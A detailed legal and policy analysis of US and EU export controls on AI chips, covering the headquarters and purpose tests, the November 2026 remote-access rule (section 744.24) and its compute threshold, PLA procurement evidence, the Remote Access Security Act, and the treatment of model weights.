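A licensing system can combine tests of nationality and purpose. Under the January 2026 policy for H200-class chips, applicants must list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is there (Federal Register, 2026). The transaction must also comply with the controls on end uses and end users. Officials thus use nationality to decide which customers to examine and purpose to help decide whether to approve the sale. This makes better use of both facts than either test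 does alone.

### The year of doubt

For about a year, many companies were unsure whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still enforced the headquarters requirement for the more powerful chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a licence requirement for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world. According to BIS, the rule also moved the headquarters requirement for the more powerful chips from section 744.23 into the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but did not explain what this meant for the older headquarters requirement.

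Careful lawyers thought the older controls survived, and the National Law Review article said so at the time. But the announcement left room for what Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* calls "inadvertent violations". BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026, saying that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy had never covered it. The November 2026 rule restated the requirement and formally removed the Diffusion Rule.

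Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the number was unclear. A single unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that it was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*.

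In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips because of the guidance. An operator that learned from the guidance that its servers had arrived without a required licence would otherwise have risked breaching General Prohibition Ten by continuing to use them. BIS gave sellers no such assurance and instead pointed them to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. It also continued not to enforce the worldwide licence requirement for buyers in countries such as Malaysia if they had no Chinese parent company, so a locally owned data centre could keep buying chips and renting them to Chinese customers.

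FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that BIS should start revoking Chinese firms' access to the chips they obtained unlawfully. The brief is right that buyers get most of what they wanted if the chips keep running. But some operators bought or hosted the chips in good faith, and BIS could have removed the doubt about the rules with one sentence in May 2025. It would be fairer to give these operators a deadline to apply for a licence or find other customers.

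### What the Chinese military wants from Nvidia

The main justification for looking at nationality is that Chinese companies may pass on computing power, or the models they make with it, to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). There is good evidence that the PLA wants both.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the corporate-intelligence company's review of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 records name a particular AI chip, including 177 that name the A100 and 58 that name the H100. Buyers include cyber and missile forces, and one cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run a well-known password-cracking program. Suppliers sometimes put Nvidia chips inside Chinese-branded servers so that the deal looked like a purchase of domestic equipment. One military logistics force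 bought machine-hours from a commercial provider instead of buying chips. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the controls have made these purchases harder but have not stopped them.

The records begin before the first chip controls, so some of the 177 may predate the ban on the A100. Reuters reviewed Chinese military papers, tenders and patents and likewise could not tell whether the military had stockpiled the chips before the restrictions (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand products do not enable anything new.

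In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick, of a Georgetown University centre, describe a more important route, in which the PLA uses models developed by civilian companies. They have analysed thousands of PLA procurement documents and found requests for systems built on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, for uses including translation, drone coordination, propaganda and cyberattacks. In May 2025 one PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to do infrared and electromagnetic modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips fill two servers, far too few to train a leading model but plenty to run and adapt one that a civilian company has already trained, partly on American-designed chips.

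The PLA keeps asking for H100s, so it evidently sees some value in them. The claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips is therefore too strong. Still, many of the tenders require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that the documents do not reveal the scale of military use.

The evidence is a much weaker guide to any one Chinese customer. Researchers who start from military tenders can learn what the military wants, but not what share of China's AI companies supply it. Civilian institutions also want the same hardware. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that Chinese universities were buying restricted Nvidia chips through regional resellers, often inside large mixed orders. A hidden purchase is therefore a sign of diversion, but not necessarily of military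 use.

The inference is stronger for DeepSeek or Alibaba, because PLA units have asked for their models by name in tenders. A supplier that has read those tenders would struggle to deny a high probability that some part of the PLA will use the next model. A prosecutor would still have to show that the user was military intelligence or a WMD programme, and that someone intended the chips at least partly for that purpose. Nationality alone is far from enough to establish a high probability of military use for a Chinese clothing retailer or hospital. The procurement evidence supports the headquarters test as a precaution far better than it supports a finding of knowledge.

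### Two training contracts

Suppose two buyers in the Philippines each order 500 H100s. The Philippines is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, and 500 chips are too few to trigger that month's data-centre rule.

The first buyer is the local subsidiary of a Shanghai clothing retailer, which wants to train a model that answers shoppers' questions. The supplier needs a licence under the headquarters test because the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, but not under the purpose test, since nothing connects the model to weapons or military intelligence. If the supplier ships without a licence, an engineer who knows this and services the servers risks breaching General Prohibition Ten, even if the model is harmless. The retailer could instead rent the same number of chips from a Philippine-owned data centre and train the same model without triggering either test.

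The second buyer is a Philippine-owned data centre. It tells the supplier that a Beijing software company will use the chips to train a model that finds warships in satellite images for a PLA naval reconnaissance unit. The supplier needs a licence before it ships because the purpose test applies, even though the buyer has no Chinese parent and so falls outside the headquarters test. An American engineer who knows about the project also needs a licence before tuning the cluster.

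If the data centre hides the customer, a supplier that hasn't ignored red flags may lack knowledge, but the data centre still knows. If the data centre already owns the chips and switches them from local work to the satellite model, it is changing their end use and needs a licence itself.

The Shanghai laboratory in the Singapore deal is a harder case than either. Assume it trains a general-purpose model, releases the weights and has no military contracts, but a PLA unit asked for its previous model in a public tender. The Singapore cloud company has no Chinese parent, so the headquarters test does not apply to the sale. Under the purpose test, the tender alone probably does not make a licence necessary if the PLA unit was an ordinary one. If it was an intelligence unit, a careful supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

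## Is renting computing power to a foreign customer an export?

Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory in the Singapore deal open an account with the cloud company, upload their code and data, and collect the results. The laboratory never receives a chip. For almost 18 years, the US government's position was that a company selling this kind of access was not exporting anything. Since 19 November 2026, a large rental can make a licence necessary, but only indirectly, through the controls on the chips.

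### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

Companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how the EAR apply to their business. In January 2009 BIS issued one on grid and cloud computing, in which customers run their own programs on a provider's machines over a network. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

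Under the EAR, a company exports something only if it sends or releases a commodity, software or technology. A provider that sells only machine time does neither, because the customer uses the server remotely and the server stays where it is. BIS also regarded the customer, not the provider, as the exporter of any data that the customer moved across a border.

A cloud company that rented out computing power could still break the rules. If it let a foreign customer download a controlled program, it was exporting the program. If an American provider knew that the customer was designing missiles in China, it was supporting a prohibited end use under section 744.6.

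The position did little harm in 2009, when no AI chips were on the control list. The alternative would have been to treat every foreign login as the shipment of a server. But once BIS listed AI chips in October 2022, a Chinese company could rent thousands of A100s from a locally owned data centre in a neighbouring country, even though it could not buy one without a licence. BIS asked for public comments on cloud access when it rewrote the chip entry in 2023, but did not restrict it then.

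The issue became urgent in the summer of 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get round US controls, as the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经) recounted in its August 2026 article *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. BIS then began mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc (2026) described those rentals as legal in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

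The Caijing article identifies three ways a Chinese customer could already face legal risk: renting while on a US blacklist, hiding behind a shell company, and moving the chips to China. Smuggling the chips and lying to obtain them are plainly illegal. It is less clear that a company on the Entity List breaks the rules merely by renting computing power, because the list restricts the supply of items. Under the 2009 opinion, giving a customer remote access does not count as supplying an item, unless the customer is considered an end user of the chips.

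### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS writes its rules, so that BIS could control remote access to an item in much the same way as its export. BIS could then require a licence for remote use of chips, even if the chips did not move.

The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. 财经 reports that the House passed the current bill, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it among the legislation "on the way". If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January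 2027, its supporters will have to start again in the next one.

### What section 744.24 requires

The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new official term for AI.) According to the same announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

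The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

According to Morrison Foerster, this control covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in entry 4A090, certain related products that the control list puts under encryption, and the software and technology that go with them. High-bandwidth memory is also in entry 3A090, but this control does not cover it.

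"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, so a seller whose customer's business plan shows a Chinese AI company as the main tenant can't claim ignorance on the grounds that no lease has been signed. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate whether their customers are directly or indirectly under Chinese ownership or control. The export control covers indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knows will pass the capacity on to a customer in Shanghai.

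The customer's purpose matters much less here than under the weapons and intelligence rules. The only use-based exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. It may be awkward to apply, because the same chips can also run language models. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns a large stake in TikTok's American business and develops the Doubao chatbot, needs computing power for both. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what a customer is running, information that cloud users usually expect to keep private.

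Chips that are already installed can also come under the control. If a Malaysian operator buys servers for a local bank and later gives a Chinese laboratory access above the threshold, it is changing the chips' end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires whoever makes that change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, to get a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

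Normally a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The rule also removes this exception, called *de minimis*, when anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a use that section 744.24 restricts. In that case, a firm that sells complete data-centre halls, with generators and cooling included, can't argue that the halls fall outside the EAR because American chips are only a fifth of the price.

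### When the 90 days apply

The licence requirement took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

Some reports mistook this for a general delay. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get their licences. The only grace period for sales is conditional, covers chips that were already on their way, and runs until 21 December. A seller who believed Johnson's account could have broken the rule with its next shipment. Johnson also wrote that the data centres are in countries under US arms embargoes, but the customers or their parent companies are the ones based there.

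### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPP scores. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the calculation is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

A customer crosses the threshold with its 759th H100. It takes far fewer processors with the GB300, the chip that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand. Each GB300 processor can perform about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, and 200 of them reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so a customer exceeds the threshold with its third rack.

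The threshold allows less training capacity with the newer chip because it counts each processor's highest score, which for the GB300 is at 4 bits. At 16 bits, a GB300 would score only about 40,000. Developers do much of their training with numbers longer than 4 bits, and 200 GB300 processors perform about a third fewer 16-bit operations than 758 H100s. As manufacturers speed up arithmetic on shorter numbers, the threshold will allow less and less training capacity.

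A laboratory can still do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's speed in 16-bit calculations. The same run would take about five months on 758 H100s. That is slow by today's standards, and a model the size of Kimi K3 would need far more computing power. The threshold seems low enough to hinder the training of a frontier model, but not of a good model from two years earlier.

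TPP also measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon is over the threshold, while one who rents 700 for two years is under it despite getting far more computing. A limit on total chip-hours would track a laboratory's training capacity better, but it would be harder to apply when the chips are sold, because the seller can't know how long each tenant will rent them.

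### The 1,000 chips in Singapore

The cloud company's 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Whether section 744.24 applies depends on how much of that total the company makes available to Chinese customers.

| Arrangement | TPP available to Chinese customers | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The Shanghai laboratory rents all 1,000 chips | 15.8 million | Yes |
| The laboratory rents 700 and a Singaporean bank rents 300 | 11.1 million | No |
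| The laboratory rents 700 and a Beijing start-up rents 100 | 12.7 million | Yes, if BIS adds the two together |
| The laboratory rents 500 in Singapore and 500 in a linked data centre in Johor | 15.8 million | Yes |

In the original deal, the laboratory rents the whole cluster. If the chip seller knows this, it needs one licence under section 744.24 because of the tenant and another because the chips are going to Singapore. If the cloud company had an American parent, the exclusion for US-headquartered companies would remove the need for the Singapore licence, but the seller would still need the one for the tenant.

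If the cloud company truthfully tells the seller that it has no customers yet, the seller may have no knowledge of a restricted use. When the Shanghai laboratory signs up six months later, the cloud company needs the licence. If the laboratory was already renting the cluster before 19 November 2026, the cloud company has until 17 February 2027 to get one.

### Why the rule controls chips and not contracts

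The new rule requires a licence for sending or transferring chips, and the rental matters because it is the chips' intended use. This differs from the common description of the rule as treating remote access as an export, which appears in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of that firm's analysis. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule considerably narrows the earlier opinions but does not entirely overturn them.

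BIS probably attached a condition to the chips because it could do so under existing law. The 2018 act lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of items, along with a limited set of activities by Americans. It doesn't clearly let BIS regulate a Malaysian company's rental contract, a power that supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want to add.

The distinction hardly matters when an operator signs a new Chinese tenant, because putting the chips to a new use can itself be a transfer. It matters more if the chips arrived lawfully and the Chinese tenant was already renting them before the rule. Nothing is being shipped and no use is changing, so it is hard to identify a transaction for BIS to license. This may be why operators that miss the 90-day deadline "face future export restrictions" under the rule, which threatens their next order of chips more than it penalizes the current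 rental.

Data centres in the United States also fall outside the rule. If Nvidia sells chips to an operator in Virginia, the sale is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, which under the EAR can happen only abroad. A Shanghai laboratory can therefore rent those chips without triggering section 744.24, though the American operator still can't knowingly support a weapons programme. American cloud companies are easier to supervise than a reseller in Johor, but it is strange that the rule restricts a rental from Malaysia and not the same rental from Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could cover both rentals.

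### Were earlier rentals legal?

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. A great deal of money depends on that status, because if the seller of the chips needed a licence and had none, General Prohibition Ten could make it illegal for anyone who knows this to keep using or servicing them.

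The operators' best argument is that BIS told the industry in writing twice, five years apart, that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. Companies invested on that basis. The Wiley alert also states that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing this access. If all these deployments had been illegal, BIS would have had no reason to give existing services 90 days to apply.

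BIS has a better case against a deployment when the lease resembles a purchase. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. Suppose a Chinese laboratory chose the servers, paid for them in advance and had sole control of them for their working life, while a Thai company held title. BIS could argue that the laboratory was the real end user and that the lease was in effect a purchase. The 2009 opinion would be a weak defence because it dealt with customers buying computing time.

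That argument doesn't work for a laboratory that rented part of a shared cluster by the month. An explanation published with a new rule can't retroactively make conduct a violation when BIS had described that conduct as outside its regulations. BIS should say which features of a lease make the tenant an end user, because operators and their banks now have to guess.

### Linked data centres, cost and sovereignty

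The 12 million limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", meaning sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this rule, an operator could put 500 chips in each of two neighbouring buildings and stay under the limit in both. However, most large cloud companies connect their sites in roughly this way so that customers can keep working when one site fails. A provider with small groups of Chinese customers in Singapore, Frankfurt and São Paulo may therefore have to count them all together.

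It is also unclear whether the limit applies to the combined computing power of unrelated customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" elsewhere. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would be far below the limit individually but well above it together. A cautious operator will use the combined total and may turn away the tenth. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and that the industry comment on the threshold and how to add up computing power across sites.

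A laboratory could also get around the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. No operator would exceed the threshold or know about the other nine, but the laboratory would have 7,000 chips. It would struggle to train one large model across them, because training requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data and ordinary connections between sites are slow. But it could easily run finished models for its customers, since each request needs only a few chips. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use, even though BIS wrote it to cover both.

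The rule's costs have appeared quickly. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold.

These figures need some care because they cover barely two weeks, mix delays with cancellations, and include the effects of the separate licence requirement for five countries. Some of the lost business was also what the rule was meant to stop. The loans are a better argument against the rule's design, because a bank that doesn't know how BIS will add up customers may refuse to finance a data centre that has no Chinese tenants. BIS could reduce that risk without weakening the control by quickly answering questions about how it adds up customers.

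The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. When a Malaysian company rents its own machines, in Malaysia, to a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve, the United States is the only country that objects. American officials can reply that nobody has to buy American technology and that a seller may attach conditions to what it sells. But US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips weakens that reply by discouraging buyers from using the main Chinese alternative.

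Still, Malaysia and Singapore have no rules of their own that limit how much computing power a Chinese laboratory can rent. If such rentals do endanger other countries, someone has to control them. An agreement with the host governments would be fairer and easier to enforce, but the United States chose to act before reaching one.

### How much do Chinese laboratories depend on overseas chips?

Chinese companies clearly use a lot of rented computing power abroad, but nobody has published a reliable figure for their share of it. Several people in the data-centre industry told 财经 that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training abroad and running their models at home. Training needs large clusters of the best chips, while a finished model can run on weaker ones. One person in the industry had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect sites in Southeast Asia.

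The region's data-centre capacity has grown fast. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 and more than 2,300 megawatts by the time of that article. These totals include American and local companies, so Chinese use in Johor is lower, probably much lower.

Chinese companies also tried to secure more capacity before the rule arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters reported on 12 November that some had contacted data-centre operators about reserving capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving some. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources. Its report is decent evidence that the companies value overseas chips, since firms with enough computing power at home would have little reason to hurry.

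Chinese laboratories have a substantial supply at home, however. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At roughly 7,000 H100s for every 10 megawatts, that would be about a million H100s, or fewer newer chips that use more power each. If even half that amount is there, cutting off rentals would slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them, and would make smuggled chips more valuable.

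SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese companies to reverse the current pattern by training their models in China and running them overseas. That makes sense under the rule, because a company can spread everyday use of a model across many small rentals but can't easily do the same with training. Running models overseas would also keep service good for foreign customers, which may matter as much commercially as training does.

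### Could EU law reach the same service?

Suppose the cloud company keeps its 1,000 H100s in Rotterdam and rents them to the Shanghai laboratory. The chips are on the EU list, so sending them to Shanghai would require an authorisation. But they stay in Rotterdam, and EU law has no equivalent of section 744.24.

The EU's definition of an export covers a listed program that the laboratory can download, but computing capacity is neither software nor technology. It is less certain whether the company "makes available" a program that the laboratory can run on the server but cannot copy. Even if it does, the cluster-management software in this deal is unlisted, so the company would need an authorisation only under a catch-all such as Article 4. The trained model raises a separate question, because it leaves the EU when the laboratory downloads it at the end.

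Technical assistance looks more promising, since the EU definition ends with "any other technical service" and the H100s are listed items. A prosecutor could argue that the company provides a technical service related to them every time it schedules a job or replaces a failed chip. The company could answer that the definition begins with technical *support*, and that its examples, such as training and advice, all involve people giving help or passing on skills. The company seems to be right about a bare rental, but the prosecutor has the better argument if the company's engineers also tune the laboratory's training runs.

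Article 8 applies only to help with a dangerous use, so it doesn't cover services to an ordinary commercial laboratory, however many chips it rents. A government that discovered a more dangerous customer might have to use other national powers, such as Germany's power to block an individual transaction.

The EU can restrict computing services without defining them as exports. In October 2025 it added high-performance computing and AI services to its sanctions on Russia. It has adopted nothing similar for China, and member states that disagree about an arms embargo would probably struggle to agree on a ban on renting chips.

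The Dutch company may still need an American licence, because the chips in Rotterdam are subject to the EAR and Section 744.24 applies to data centres in Europe as well as Asia. If the company first rents the chips to a Dutch hospital and then switches all 1,000 chips to the Shanghai laboratory, it needs permission from the American government, but not from the EU or the Dutch government.

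## Can these rules reach model weights, software and AI know-how?

When the Shanghai laboratory finishes training on its rented H100s, it downloads the model, which is the most valuable thing the chips produced. The chips themselves stay in the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive and takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection.

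American and European export laws apply to software and technology sent electronically, so a download can be an export. But most AI models are not on any control list, and since November 2026 American companies have usually not needed a licence to send their model weights abroad.

### Weights, code, methods and skill

Export law sorts intangible items into software and technology. The code that runs a training job is software, because it consists of instructions a computer carries out. An unpublished account of how to train a model, including which data to use and in what order, is technology.

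Model weights don't fit neatly into the category of software or technology. They are numbers rather than instructions, and an engineer can't learn how to build a model by reading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, described AI models as "software programs" but listed their weights as technology. The US definition of technology can cover weights because it includes information for using software. The EU's definition refers to information about goods, so a European lawyer might do better to treat weights as part of the program that loads them. The classification matters for deemed exports, which cover technology and source code but not compiled programs.

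An engineer's general skill is neither software nor technology, so the rules on technical assistance apply when the engineer gives a customer only general advice. But if the engineer e-mails the customer the unpublished settings from a former employer's training run, that is a transfer of technology.

| What moves | Category | On the US control list in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general-purpose model | Technology, under the 2025 rule | No |
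| Ordinary training and cluster code | Software | No |
| Unpublished method for training a general-purpose model | Technology | No |
| Unpublished design of an H100-class chip | Technology | Yes |
| Software specially designed for developing such a chip | Software | Yes |
| An engineer's general skill | Service | No, but separate rules cover some help |

The technology entries cover information that is specifically responsible for an item reaching the controlled level of performance, such as the design of an H100's processing units. A training method does not become listed technology merely because it runs on listed chips. A better way of choosing training data, for example, is not covered.

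Companies that want to protect such methods therefore rely mostly on secrecy and trade-secret law. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors in such a case have to prove theft, but an American company that willingly sold the same methods to an ordinary commercial laboratory in China would usually break neither trade-secret law nor export law.

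### Uploads, downloads and logins

Uploading a file to a server abroad is an export, even if the sender owns the server. An American laboratory that copies its weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt has exported them to Germany. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that making software available for people abroad to download is also an export.

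The EAR make an exception for files that stay encrypted from sender to recipient. The encryption must meet a set standard, and the sender must not intentionally store the file in Russia or a D:5 country. The laboratory can therefore keep an encrypted backup in Singapore without exporting the weights there. But to run the model in Singapore, it has to decrypt the weights, and the exception no longer applies. Giving someone a password or decryption key can also require a licence if the giver knows that it will release controlled technology or software.

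Whether a login results in an export depends on what the person receives. Letting a foreign customer only run a program on an American server is generally not an export, but letting a foreign engineer log in to an American company's code library and read the source code is. If the engineer could have opened the files but never did, nothing has been released, because the EAR require that the person actually see the technology or code.

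This works badly for weights in one respect, because an administrator who can copy a company's best model in an afternoon has received nothing until the copying starts, and by then a licence requirement is little use. Access controls and monitoring do more to protect the weights at that point than export law can.

### How entry 4E091 worked

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the US control list under a new code, 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS chose weights because outsiders can often find or reconstruct a model's design and code, but need thousands of advanced chips to produce their own weights. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove a model's safeguards.

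BIS used the number of training operations to estimate a model's ability, reasoning that models generally improve with more computing. The threshold was high for its time. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the 1,000 H100s in the Singapore deal would perform about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and need eight years to reach the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

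The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and selection of data. A developer could therefore improve a model by selecting better data without moving closer to the threshold.

An exporter would have needed a licence for every foreign destination, with an exception for companies based in 18 partner countries. The partners included Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members, but not Singapore, Poland or Portugal. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could also have stored weights elsewhere, except in Macau and the D:5 countries, if the data centre met security conditions. BIS would have presumed denial for most other transfers, reasoning that a single leak could put a model permanently in a terrorist group's hands.

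The rule also reached models that foreigners trained abroad. BIS treated a data centre as a kind of factory, so weights produced on a cluster of chips under US export controls were subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large enough closed model on H100s in Norway could have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Further training on other chips would not have removed the model from US jurisdiction.

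### Open models and the moving threshold

BIS left published weights out of 4E091. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and judged that the benefits of open models to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks "for now".

It also left out closed models that were less capable than the best open one. If matching the best open model would take *C* operations, the entry covered a closed model only when its training operations reached both 10<sup>26</sup> and *C*. A developer could train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of *C*, whichever was higher, without bringing it under the control. For example, if *C* were 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the limit on extra training would be 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

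This made sense, because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is freely available. But it meant that a Chinese company could remove American models from the control by publishing a stronger one. On 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests despite being trained with far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. R1 showed how quickly a threshold based on training computation could stop reflecting a model's ability, though the entry still had a purpose because American laboratories were already working on stronger models.

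### The warning to computing providers

The rule added a red flag for companies that rent out computing power. If a provider helped to train an above-threshold model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the partner countries, BIS saw a "substantial risk" that someone would export the weights without a licence. The provider had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

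Suppose an American cloud company in Virginia trained such a model for the US subsidiary of a Singaporean firm. Renting out the computing power would not itself have been an export. But if the subsidiary then sent the weights to its parent without a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security could have accused the cloud company of aiding the violation.

This was a practical way to involve the provider, because the provider knows roughly how much computing a customer has used. A customer who spread the training across several providers would have been harder to notice. Now that 4E091 is gone, a Shanghai laboratory that trains an ordinary commercial model in Virginia can usually download the weights without a licence.

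### Removal without a replacement

Companies did not have to comply with the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights until 15 May 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. BIS later confirmed that the rule had "never been enforced". On 19 November 2026 it removed most of what was left, including the weight control, 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing but did not replace the control on weights.

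The removal probably had little effect on where the best closed weights went. BIS itself assessed that developers held them closely, and a company that charges for access to its model has strong reasons not to hand it over. Theft is the greater danger, and a licence requirement does little to prevent it.

The loss of the security conditions is more serious. An American company can now place its weights in a poorly protected data centre in most countries without breaking a list-based export rule. Companies will often avoid doing so to protect their product, but they would suffer only part of the harm if a foreign intelligence service stole a model that can find flaws in power-grid software. A narrow rule on storing the most capable closed models abroad would have been worth keeping, preferably with a threshold based on tested abilities as well as computing power.

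### What still applies to unlisted weights and code

An item removed from the control list is still subject to the EAR. Unpublished American model weights are now generally EAR99, the category for unlisted items. A company still needs a licence to send them to almost anyone in Cuba, Iran or North Korea, to a company on the Entity List, or to a buyer in any country if it knows the buyer will use them for a nuclear weapon. The rule on military-intelligence uses also applies.

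BIS can also send an is-informed letter. Letters may suit weights better than chips, because thousands of resellers can trade in chips but only a few American companies hold the most capable closed models. BIS could place a dangerous model under export controls within a day by sending a letter to each of those companies. The objections to secret and open-ended letters would apply here too, so BIS should follow any letter with a public rule.

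Weights trained abroad are harder for the United States to control. The Shanghai laboratory produced its model in Singapore, and the special rule that would have treated the cluster as a factory for weights no longer exists. The chips remain subject to the EAR, but that alone does not make everything produced on them subject to it. The laboratory may not need an American licence to download its own model, even if the cloud company needed one to let it use the cluster.

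The EU's Article 4 covers unlisted weights if someone exports them for one of its three uses. Article 5 adds a separate catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, products specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data and communications. An exporter needs an authorisation if its government has told it the item may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authority.

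A model specially designed to identify dissidents in intercepted phone calls could fall under Article 5. A general-purpose language model that a police force later adapted for this purpose probably could not, because its developer did not specially design it for surveillance. As with military uses, the law covers specialised products much better than general-purpose ones.

Section 744.6 applies to Americans who knowingly help a Chinese military-intelligence institute train or adapt a model, even if the weights and code come from outside the United States.

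### Software for chips

Software and technology for advanced chips remain on the list. In December 2024 BIS added controls on software that improves chip-making machines or helps to design advanced chips. Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026 controls on data centres and on the five diversion-risk countries both also cover software and technology related to the chips.

The list entries mainly concern developing and making the hardware, so "related" software does not include every program that runs on an H100. The cluster-management software in the Singapore deal, for example, is not covered. But a company that sends its customer the unpublished design of the chip's processing units is exporting listed technology, even if the customer only wants to make its training code run faster.

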